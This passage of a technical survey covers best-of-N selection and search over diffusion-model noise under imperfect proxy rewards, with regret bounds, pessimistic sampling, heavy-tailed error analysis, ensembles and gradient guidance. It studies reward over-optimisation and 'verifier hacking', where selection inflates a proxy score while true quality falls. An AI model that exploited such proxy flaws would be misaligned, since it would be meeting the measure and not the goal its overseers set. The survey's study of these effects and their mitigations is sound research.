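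The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak for each proxy was the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The data rule out rapid growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

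More data helps little either way, since 500 times as much raises √(log M) by only 40%. The theory also explains why the gold reward levels off, but not why it then falls. Its proxy is the average gold reward given the data, so any rule that selects answers using that data has equal expected gold and proxy rewards. The decline requires a proxy with more systematic errors.

### What a given reward error can cost

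Scaling curves describe particular reward models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead ask how much harm a reward error of a given size can do in the worst case. They measure the error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's outputs. The regret is how far the expected true reward falls short of that of some better distribution π*, and the coverage C describes how easily the base model p can produce what π* produces:

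C = the average, over samples x from π*, of π*(x) / p(x)

If π* is the base model restricted to its best 1% of outputs, C is 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only samples, their base probabilities and their proxy scores can guarantee a small regret when Cε² is large. For any such method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case with regret of at least ¼·√(Cε²). This is because all of the proxy's error may fall on outputs to which π* assigns probability. For example, an average squared error of 0.001 over all outputs could be an average of 0.1 within the best 1%. The typical error there would be √(Cε²), or about 0.32. Extra computation cannot help because further samples provide information about the true reward only through the same proxy.

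For best-of-N, they prove that once N is larger than about C · log(R/ε), where R is the top of the reward scale, the regret is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term covers the risk that the N draws contain nothing as good as a sample from π*, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the risk of choosing an output because the proxy overrates it. It follows from the fact that best-of-N never makes an output more than N times as likely as before. With q for the best-of-N distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

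average |error| under q = average under p of (q/p) · |error| ≤ √( average under p of (q/p)² ) · ε ≤ √N · ε

The last step holds because the average of (q/p)² under p equals the average of q/p under q, which is at most N.

Balancing the two terms gives a best N that grows as ε^(−2/3) and a regret bound that shrinks as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The lower bound for all methods shrinks as ε, so halving the reward error halves that bound but reduces the best-of-N regret bound by only 37%. The gap is real, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct one case in which best-of-N has a regret of order ε^(2/3) and another in which its regret is of order √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

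The construction that shows harm from large N relies on errors in outputs that the base model seldom produces. In the worst case, the proxy overrates a share 1/N of the outputs by ε·√N and ranks them at the top, and best-of-N then picks one of them about 63% of the time. The harmful case can be different for each N, so this does not show that every flawed reward fails at large N. The bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. In the rare-exploit example, ε² is 0.001, so √(N·ε²) is 0.18 at N = 31, but exploits reduce the true reward by only 0.03.

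Best-of-N does better if π* makes no output more than C∞ times as likely as the base model does. With about C∞ · log(R/ε) samples, its regret is then of order √(C∞·ε²), again ignoring logarithms. This is the best possible rate in ε, although C∞ is often much larger than C. For questions with right and wrong answers, the natural π* is the base model restricted to right answers. C and C∞ are then equal, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal.

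Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N with a quantity that does not grow with N. The bound uses the largest error on any output instead of the average error, and it includes a factor that grows as the top-rated outputs become rarer. In the rare-exploit example, the largest error is about 1 and the bound is more than 30, although the regret cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only when the proxy is nearly right on every output.

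### Rejection sampling with a limit on trust

In best-of-N, a single number sets both how many candidates there are and how far the method trusts the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples approximately from

q(x) = p(x) · max{0, (proxy reward of x − λ) / β}

Here β sets the amount of caution, and λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The distribution drops outputs that score below λ and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed λ, whereas the reward-tilted distribution weights outputs exponentially. It maximises expected proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² under p. This penalty is suitable because the Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds the harm from reward errors in terms of the average of (q/p)² under p, which equals the chi-squared divergence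 plus one.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the λ for which max{0, (score − λ)/β} averages 1 over the batch.
3. Go through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to this weight, and return the first one accepted.

The theory uses a fresh batch in step 3, but the experiments reuse the first batch and fall back on best-of-N if no answer passes.

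In the rare-exploit example, setting β to 0.005 gives a λ of about 0.90 and limits any output's weight to about 20. The sampler therefore returns an exploit about 2% of the time, however many samples it draws, and its expected true reward is 0.95. Best-of-N reaches 0.94 at its best N, as does the reward-tilted distribution at its best λ, but best-of-N falls to 0.37 when N is 1,000.

With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √(Cε²), which matches the lower bound for all methods. This requires on the order of R·√C/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, and drawing more does not weaken the guarantee. But the right β is about ε/√C, and ε and C are normally unknown, so β still needs tuning.

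Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), with about 20,000 answers per problem. They used four reward models as proxies, and the true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for best-of-N with N = 8,192 and then for the pessimistic sampler with the best β. Standard errors are about one to two points.

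| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / +0.3 | +1.2 / +1.3 | +5.7 / +5.4 | +5.9 / +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / +4.2 | +22.5 / +25.4 | +58.3 / +57.3 | +63.7 / +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / +5.2 | +11.5 / +14.4 | +27.4 / +27.5 | +30.5 / +29.7 |

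With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N at this N gave worse answers than a single sample for every base model. The accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell as N grew, while the proxy score kept rising. The pessimistic sampler avoided this loss of accuracy. With the two strongest reward models, however, best-of-N was generally as good as the pessimistic sampler or better, and it was ahead by more than ten points for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM.

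The comparison gives the pessimistic sampler an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at a large value. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, which the theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers. The experiments therefore support the claim that the sampler is safer when N is too large, but not the claim that it gives better answers than best-of-N with a carefully tuned N.

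### The tail of the reward error

Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores of right and wrong answers to a single GSM8K problem. With ArmoRM, the highest-scoring answer was right, so best-of-N always selects a right answer when N is large enough. At large N, a reward model's average accuracy matters less than whether the answers it scores highest are right.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. It considers outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and lets the threshold rise, which resembles best-of-N with growing N. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of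 the selected outputs returns to that of the base model. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error. The true value is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has variance 3. The mean true value at a given proxy score peaks at about 1.0 for scores between 3 and 4, then drops to 0.41 at a score of 10 and 0.20 at 20. A score of 20 almost certainly comes from one huge error. If the error is instead Gaussian with the same variance, the mean true value is always a quarter of the proxy score, so it is 2.5 at a score of 10 and 5 at 20.

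Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safeguard. Suppose a distribution gives probability c/t to outputs with a proxy reward above t. This adds about c to the expected proxy reward and roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)) nats to the divergence, where P(t) is the base probability of such outputs. For a heavy tail, choosing t large enough can make log(1/P(t)) small relative to t, so the added divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero. An optimiser can therefore raise the expected proxy reward by any amount with almost no divergence while the true value stays the same.

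Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. The scores of 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat under the Starling 7B reward model were close to Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured the proxy reward, not its error, though a light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error.

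A light tail alone does not make selection safe. In the rare-exploit example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the distribution has no heavy tail, but selection still ruins the output. The proxy overrates only worthless outputs, so its error is not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

### Stopping early, smoothing and combining rewards

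If a modest N is best, one can try to find it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. Let r(u) be the mean true reward of answers at proxy quantile u. Best-of-N has an expected true reward of ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, and setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for a peak:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

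As N increases, answers with proxy scores above the e^(−1/N) quantile become more common and those below it become rarer. At the N where true reward peaks, the gain in true reward from the first group exactly offsets the loss from the second. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this N numerically from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It therefore requires collecting true scores once, from people or from a judge too expensive for routine use.

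Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, its expected value has at most one peak or trough as N varies, but the theorem needs an extra condition. Suppose that answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy score have a true reward of 1, as do the top 0.01%, and that all others have a true reward of 0. The expected true reward is then 0.99^N − 0.9^N + 1 − 0.9999^N, which is 0.71 at N = 25, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. There is only one peak if r(u) rises and then falls, as in many practical cases, but solving the equation does not guarantee the best N in general.

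Soft best-of-N with a moderate λ is another way to hedge against a flawed reward. Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With proxies trained on noisy preference labels, tuning either N or λ avoided the decline in true reward. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

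How much smoothing helps depends on the quality of the reward. Aminian and colleagues used two reward models to select harmless answers from a small language model, with another language model as the judge. With the weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small because no method moved the harmlessness score far from about 0.5. With the stronger reward model, selection raised the score substantially.

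An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. An exploit then succeeds only if it works on every model. Suppose two models each have an exploit rate of one in a thousand but otherwise rank answers perfectly. If their exploits are independent, only one answer in a million exploits both, and the best N rises from about 31 to about 1,000. If a tenth of the first model's exploits also work on the second, the best N is only about 100. If the models share all their exploits, the best N stays at about 31.

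Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share flaws, such as favouring long answers, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models correlate substantially with one another. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles as a way to reduce over-optimisation, while Khalaf and colleagues say such remedies have had varying success. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

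## Searching over a diffusion model's initial noise

Random search over the initial noise is the same as best-of-N, so the results of the last two sections apply to it. Searches that adapt to earlier rewards need separate treatment. Ma and colleagues compared random search with two adaptive searches as ways to use computation that would be wasted on extra denoising steps.

### Why more denoising steps stop helping

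A sampler with few steps follows the path from noise to image coarsely. Smaller steps reduce that error, but not the errors in the network's noise estimates, which accumulate along the path. Even with a perfect network, infinitely many steps would only give an exact draw from the base distribution, so the image would be typical rather than unusually good. According to Ma and colleagues, the gains from adding steps usually flatten after a few dozen network evaluations.

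*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) reports scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. SANA-1.5 scored 63.0% with 4 steps, 78.8% with 12 and 79.4% with 16. SANA-Sprint, a version trained to finish in very few steps, scored 71.6% with one step and 71.4% with 30. Generating 15 one-step images and selecting the best took no longer than those 30 steps, about 1.65 seconds, and raised the score to 80.9%.

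### Three search algorithms

Random search draws N noise vectors independently, generates an image from each and returns the image with the highest reward.

Zero-order search makes small changes to one noise vector. The name means that it uses reward values but no derivatives.

1. Draw a random noise vector, the pivot.
2. Pick N neighbours at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Generate and score an image from each neighbour.
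4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and return to step 2.

On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues gained little from more than four neighbours, so they used extra computation to run more rounds.

Search over paths starts from partly denoised images.

1. Draw N noise vectors and denoise them to an intermediate noise level.
2. Make M copies of each partly denoised image and add different fresh noise to each copy.
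3. Denoise every copy by slightly more than step 2 added, score its estimated clean image x̂₀, and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, then return the best of the N finished images.

### How far each search can move the images

The best-of-N bound on KL divergence also applies to random search, for the noise and, by the data-processing inequality, for the images. For 96 candidates, the bound is about 3.6 nats.

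Any rule that returns one of N independent draws, even if it ranks the candidates against one another, returns an image from a set A with probability at most 1 − (1 − p(A))^N, where p(A) is the probability that a single draw falls in A. Best-of-N reaches this limit for its top-ranked images, so no other rule can return those images with higher probability.

Zero-order search has no such guarantee, because each candidate depends on earlier rewards. This dependence can have a large effect. Suppose the reward is the first component of the noise vector, and the search always moves to the better of two neighbours. Each neighbour is 0.995 times the pivot plus enough fresh Gaussian noise to restore a variance of 1. After K moves, the reward averages 11.3 × (1 − 0.995^K).

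| Images generated | Mean reward, random search | Mean reward, zero-order search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| 960 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

Zero-order search starts more slowly than random search but then moves the noise much further from the Gaussian. At 400 images its noise is about 25 nats away, while random search cannot exceed 5. Checking the length of the noise vector would not detect this shift, because a vector with 65,536 components has a typical length of 256 and the shift adds only 0.1, less than the ordinary variation between random draws. Real rewards are not linear in the noise, so the point at which zero-order search overtakes random search will vary.

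### What search gains on FLUX.1

Ma and colleagues tested the algorithms on FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, using the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark. Each search had a budget of 2,880 NFE, enough for 96 candidates at 30 steps. The three rewards were Aesthetic Score, which predicts how people would rate an image's visual quality and ignores the prompt, CLIPScore, which measures how well the image matches the text, and ImageReward, which predicts people's overall preferences. An ensemble ranked the candidates under each reward and chose the one with the best average rank, so the scores didn't need a common scale. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then graded the resulting images from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for random search.

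| Reward used to select | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

The rise in ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.58 shows only that selection raised the score it maximised, so the held-out columns are better evidence of quality. Selecting by ImageReward also improved CLIPScore and the grade, whereas selecting by Aesthetic Score lowered CLIPScore and selecting by CLIPScore lowered Aesthetic Score. Selecting by the ensemble produced the highest grade. With 64 candidates, its gains were mainly in originality (67.6 to 75.4), emotional resonance (74.0 to 79.3) and accuracy to the prompt (89.4 to 93.8), while visual quality rose by only 0.6 points and internal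 consistency did not change. A language model's grades only approximate human judgement, and people may value originality differently.

Both adaptive searches also improved the images, but random search scored higher on whichever single reward it used and received a higher grade in all four cases. With ImageReward, for example, zero-order search reached 1.50 and search over paths reached 1.49.

The best reward depends on the task. T2I-CompBench tests whether images match prompts about colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and complex scenes. With 64 candidates per image, selecting by ImageReward raised the shape score from 0.52 to 0.63 and the spatial score from 0.24 to 0.32. Selecting by Aesthetic Score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58. The ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories, probably because one of its three members scores images without using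 the prompt.

Search can also help a smaller model match a larger one. With roughly a tenth of the computation that FLUX.1-dev needs for one image, PixArt-Σ with the ensemble matched it on CLIPScore and ImageReward and got a higher grade (85.6 against 84.3). With about 2.6 times the computation, the grade was 87.0. These compute ratios are rough estimates, and PixArt-Σ already had a slightly higher grade without search (84.7), so search explains only part of its lead. On ImageNet, a medium-sized model with search beat a larger one without it at small budgets, but the smallest model started too far behind to catch up.

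### Verifier hacking and the loss of variety

On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues generated images for given classes and selected those that a classifier assigned most strongly to the requested class. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score, which rises when a standard classifier recognises the images confidently, kept improving. Beyond a certain number, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features between generated and real images, got worse. Precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose, while recall (the share of real images that the generated set covers) fell.

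Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, but FID worsened mostly because the images became less varied, not because individual images got worse. Best-of-N reduces variety even when the reward is accurate, and a reward that scores one image at a time cannot measure variety. When they chose each image for its effect on the FID of the whole set, FID improved. That experiment optimised the evaluation metric directly, so it shows only that a reward for whole sets can work in principle.

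Both adaptive searches reduced the loss of variety. Each run starts from its own random noise and ends nearby, so the selected noises stay spread out. This depends on the search staying close to its starting point. With a larger step size, zero-order search had a better Inception Score, but its FID began to worsen after about 1,000 NFE.

Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged and the selected images remain within the learned distribution. They report that selecting for Aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore by about 2%, and contrast this with earlier fine-tuning experiments in which the same kinds of reward collapsed a model onto a single type of image. The argument is sound for random search in that no image becomes more than N times as likely as before. This limit does not guarantee good images, because the base distribution may contain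 rare images that score highly without being good. The argument is weaker for zero-order search, which also leaves the network unchanged but can move to noise that random sampling would practically never produce.

Some rewards are easier to exploit than others. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) selected images with several rewards, then evaluated them with the same reward and with others. Using ImageReward for both raised the score by 270%, compared with 40% for HPSv3, another preference model, and 26% for VQAScore, which is based on a model's answers to questions about the image. The percentage exaggerates the difference, because ImageReward is centred near zero and its baseline was low. A better sign of exploitation is that its scores levelled off after only a few candidates. Selecting with general vision-language models, which were not trained on any of the evaluation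 metrics, improved all of those metrics by 6–14%.

Using one model for guidance and another for selection can help, for the same reason an ensemble does. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered an unconditional ImageNet model towards chosen classes by combining a classifier's gradient with best-of-8 selection. A third classifier recognised the intended class in 35.8% of the images when one classifier did both jobs, and in 49.2% when a second classifier made the selection.

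### Adaptive search with larger budgets

Random search beat zero-order search on FLUX.1-dev with 96 candidates. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) reports the opposite order on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model, with 400 images allowed per prompt. The mean ImageReward was −0.16 without search, 1.44 with random search, 1.50 with zero-order search and 1.62 with the paper's own trust-region search.

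Trust-region search spends about a fifth of its budget on random noise vectors and keeps the best few as centres. It then changes randomly chosen components of each centre. The changes grow by half after a run of successes and shrink after a run of failures. After every batch, the search moves the centres to the best noise vectors found so far. The search therefore starts broad and later concentrates on promising regions.

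The reversal fits the simple example, where zero-order search starts slowly and overtakes random search as the budget grows. The models and settings also differed, so budget may not be the only reason. The search maximised the same reward used for scoring, so the scores do not establish that the images were better.

In their other experiments, Schweiger and colleagues also report measures that the search did not optimise. When they searched for molecules with three target properties, trust-region search reduced the average error from 1.21 to 0.39, while random search reduced it to 0.47. The share of stable molecules fell only slightly, from 88.3% to 85.7% with trust-region search and 84.2% with random search. Adaptive search can therefore optimise an objective further than random search without its outputs becoming visibly unrealistic, although no theorem guarantees this.

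The results are for proteins with 50 residues. Designability estimates whether some amino-acid sequence would fold into the generated shape, and the diversity score is based on clustering the shapes.

| Method | Designability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Random search | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Zero-order search | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Trust-region search | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| CMA-ES | 0.62 | 0.19 |

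As on ImageNet, zero-order search preserved more variety than random search, and here it also achieved a higher reward. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly fits a Gaussian to the best noise vectors, preserved the least variety, so making a search adaptive is not enough to preserve variety.

Adaptive search is inefficient if most changes to the noise hardly affect the image. Ye and colleagues found that coarse (low-frequency) patterns in the noise largely determine the image's structure, while equally strong changes to fine patterns have little visible effect. Their search therefore holds the fine patterns fixed and draws the coarse part from a Gaussian. It keeps the best-scoring draws, shifts the Gaussian's mean and variance towards theirs, and repeats. Each update takes the search distribution further from the one the model was trained to start from.

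Ye and colleagues argue that fixing the fine patterns prevents the search from finding imperceptible textures that inflate the score. This is plausible, but fixing the patterns cannot stop a search from exploiting a reward that fails to penalize missing objects or scores the layout incorrectly.

### Tree search over denoising

The possible continuations of a partly denoised image form a tree if the sampler adds fresh noise. Zhang and colleagues applied two standard tree-search methods. One of them, breadth-first search, is a form of particle resampling that gives more continuations to images whose estimated clean versions score well. With a deterministic sampler, this search can only drop weak candidates.

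Depth-first search works on one image at a time. If the image's estimated score falls below the threshold for its current stage, the search adds noise back and tries again from an earlier stage, up to a fixed number of times. Difficult prompts trigger more retries, so they receive more computation. On prompts about object attributes and relationships, depth-first search outperformed best-of-N and used up to half as much computation. The search used the benchmark's own graders as rewards, which would not normally be available.

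Other methods explore the tree more thoroughly. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) uses the rewards of finished images to improve its estimates for earlier branches, and it samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many runs. A variant that searches for the highest reward instead reached an ImageReward of 1.59 in the Stable Diffusion comparison by Schweiger and colleagues, but took 925 seconds per prompt, four times as long as trust-region search. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) notes that the computation required for full Monte Carlo tree search grows with the square of the number of denoising steps.

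Choosing only the next step takes less compute. The local search in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories* (2026) tries several noise draws at a step, scores the estimated clean image for each and keeps the best. Each candidate takes one function evaluation, but the choice depends on an estimate that may be poor early on.

Counting function evaluations leaves out the compute used for scoring, which can exceed that of a denoising step. Rawal and colleagues gave each method up to 300 seconds per prompt and averaged its score over the whole period. Best-of-N beat breadth-first, depth-first and zero-order search in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. For FLUX.1-dev on GenAI-Bench, the averages were 0.60 for best-of-N, 0.57 for zero-order search, 0.51 for depth-first search and 0.44 for breadth-first search.

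The tree searches did worse than best-of-N because they score images frequently. Zero-order search scores each image only once, as best-of-N does, so its weaker results more likely come from its narrower exploration. Across methods and models, candidate diversity correlated with final quality (r = 0.75), although methods that generate more images also tend to produce more diverse sets. Tree search could still outperform best-of-N when the reward is quick to compute and the generator is slow.

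### Cheaper candidates and cheaper scoring

If trying many images matters most, the obvious improvement is to use less compute per trial. Rawal and colleagues' Flash-BoN generates rough drafts by stopping early, skipping some of the network's layers and extrapolating the outputs of others from previous steps, then finishes only the best draft. On GenAI-Bench, this raised the time-averaged score from 0.60 to 0.68 for both of the larger models.

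Bucciarelli and colleagues speed up scoring instead. Image generators usually work in a compressed space, so an ordinary scorer needs the decoder to produce pixels, which it then encodes again. Their Verifier on Hidden States passes the activations of one of the generator's middle layers to a small language model, which estimates whether the image will match the prompt. The later layers and the decoder need to run only for the selected candidate. Generating and scoring a candidate takes 102 milliseconds instead of 277.

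| Time per prompt | GenEval, ordinary scorer | GenEval, hidden-state scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because each extra candidate adds less. The scorer must also be trained separately for each generator. Both scorers were trained on labels from GenEval's automatic evaluator, so the comparison is fair, but the benchmark is not a fully independent test of either.

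Another shortcut is to screen noise vectors with a faster model. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compared how a full diffusion model and its one-step version ranked images generated from the same noise. The rankings agreed fairly well on simple visual properties such as brightness, with rank correlations of up to 0.80, but the correlation never exceeded 0.12 for CLIPScore, ImageReward or Aesthetic Score. A fast model can therefore help find noise that gives a bright image, but not noise that puts the right objects in it. Hidden-state scoring avoids this problem because the same one-step model produces both the candidates and the final image.

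### Autoregressive image models

Some image generators produce tokens in sequence, as language models do. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) studied Infinity-2B, which builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. At each stage, the paper's beam search completes each partial image in several ways, scores the finished images and keeps the few partial images that led to the best scores.

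This has two advantages over tree search in a diffusion model. The scorer rates finished images instead of blurry predictions, and the completions share the work already done. With three partial images and five completions of each, every stage produces 15 images, or 195 over 13 stages. Completing an image takes 13 network runs from the first stage, 12 from the second and so on down to one, so the search needs 15 × 91 = 1,365 runs. Generating 195 images separately would need 195 × 13 = 2,535.

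With ImageReward as the reward, beam search raised Infinity-2B's score on DrawBench from 0.94 to 1.59 with 1,365 evaluations and to 1.68 with 2,730. FLUX.1-dev, which has six times as many parameters, reached 1.58 with 2,880. Random search over 390 images raised Infinity only to 1.52, so Infinity outscored FLUX.1-dev only with beam search. Evaluations of different architectures take different amounts of compute, and Riise and colleagues treat the comparison as an order-of-magnitude guide.

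The reported average gains on T2I-CompBench are 11.3 percentage points for Infinity and 5.7 for FLUX.1-dev, but the two models were guided by different rewards. The Infinity results used LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and the FLUX results used the ensemble, which was not the best reward for this benchmark. Results with ImageReward are available for both models.

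| Model and search | Images scored | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numbers | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, none | – | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev, random | 64 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Infinity-2B, none | – | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Infinity-2B, random | 195 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
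| Infinity-2B, beam | 195 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

With the same reward, Infinity gains about 9 points on average with beam search and FLUX.1-dev gains about 7, and their final scores are close. Matching a much larger model is notable, but most of Infinity's improvement on this benchmark comes from scoring many images, not from beam search. Riise and colleagues also took the success of random search on FLUX.1-dev as a sign that diffusion models are poorly suited to structured search. Later results for trust-region search suggest that this conclusion was too strong.

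Search on autoregressive models fails in ways similar to noise search on diffusion models. Aesthetic-guided beam search raised Infinity's Aesthetic Score from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered its CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) also reports verifier hacking, and adds that if the generator rarely produces the right overall structure, search may improve local details without correcting the composition.

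## Adding the reward's gradient to the sampling process

A search over initial noise gets one number, the reward, from each image it generates. If the reward is differentiable, a single backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every pixel, so gradient guidance can correct an image during generation. This could take much less computation than searching. In the Gaussian example with r(x) = x, a single run with exact guidance draws from the reward-tilted distribution, which has a slightly higher mean reward than best-of-100 at the same KL divergence.

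### The exact guidance term

A diffusion sampler needs the score at every noise level. To sample from the reward-tilted distribution π instead of the base distribution p, it needs the score of noisy images made from π. Let k(xₜ | x₀) be the Gaussian density of the noisy image xₜ given the clean image x₀. The density of noisy images made from π is then

πₜ(xₜ) = ∫ π(x₀) · k(xₜ | x₀) dx₀

= (1/Z) · ∫ p(x₀) · exp(λ · r(x₀)) · k(xₜ | x₀) dx₀

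= (1/Z) · pₜ(xₜ) · hₜ(xₜ), where hₜ(xₜ) = E[ exp(λ · r(x₀)) | xₜ ]

The last line follows from Bayes' rule, because p(x₀) · k(xₜ | x₀) equals pₜ(xₜ) times the probability density of x₀ given xₜ. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant Z:

∇ log πₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log hₜ(xₜ)

*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this result as a theorem. In practice, the sampler replaces the noise estimate ε̂ with ε̂ − √(1 − αₜ) · ∇ log hₜ(xₜ) and otherwise runs as before.

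The formula holds in the Gaussian example. Given xₜ, the clean value has mean √αₜ · xₜ and variance 1 − αₜ, so log hₜ is λ√αₜ · xₜ plus a constant, and its gradient is λ√αₜ. Adding this to the base score −xₜ gives −(xₜ − λ√αₜ), the score of a Gaussian with mean λ√αₜ. Adding noise to the tilted distribution produces the same Gaussian.

Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the same term by reweighting whole sampling paths by exp(λ · reward of the final sample). For a sampler that adds noise of scale σₜ, this adds σₜ² · ∇ log hₜ to the drift, the non-random part of each small movement. In the equivalent deterministic sampler, the added term is half as large. The result is exact only if the final sample is independent of the initial noise. Otherwise, some starting points lead to higher rewards than others, and a sampler that starts from ordinary Gaussian noise draws the better ones too rarely. The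 "memoryless" noise schedule guarantees independence and makes the two derivations give the same deterministic sampler. It requires unlimited noise at the very start, so practical samplers use less. A correction scaled to that weaker noise moves the samples too little.

### Replacing the expectation

The logarithm of hₜ is λ times the ideal forecast of the reward, and for most rewards this forecast has no formula. Estimating hₜ by sampling would mean completing xₜ many times with fresh noise, scoring every result and averaging exp(λ · reward), at every denoising step. Rare, high-reward results dominate this average. Early in sampling in the Gaussian example with λ = 3, the variance of exp(λ · reward) is about 8,100 times its squared mean, so an estimate accurate to 10% takes about 810,000 completions for one step of one sample. Taking the logarithm of the average also biases the result downwards.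 *Contrastive Energy Prediction* instead trains a network to compare noisy samples by the rewards of their clean versions. The optimal network gives the exact guidance term, but every new reward requires more training.

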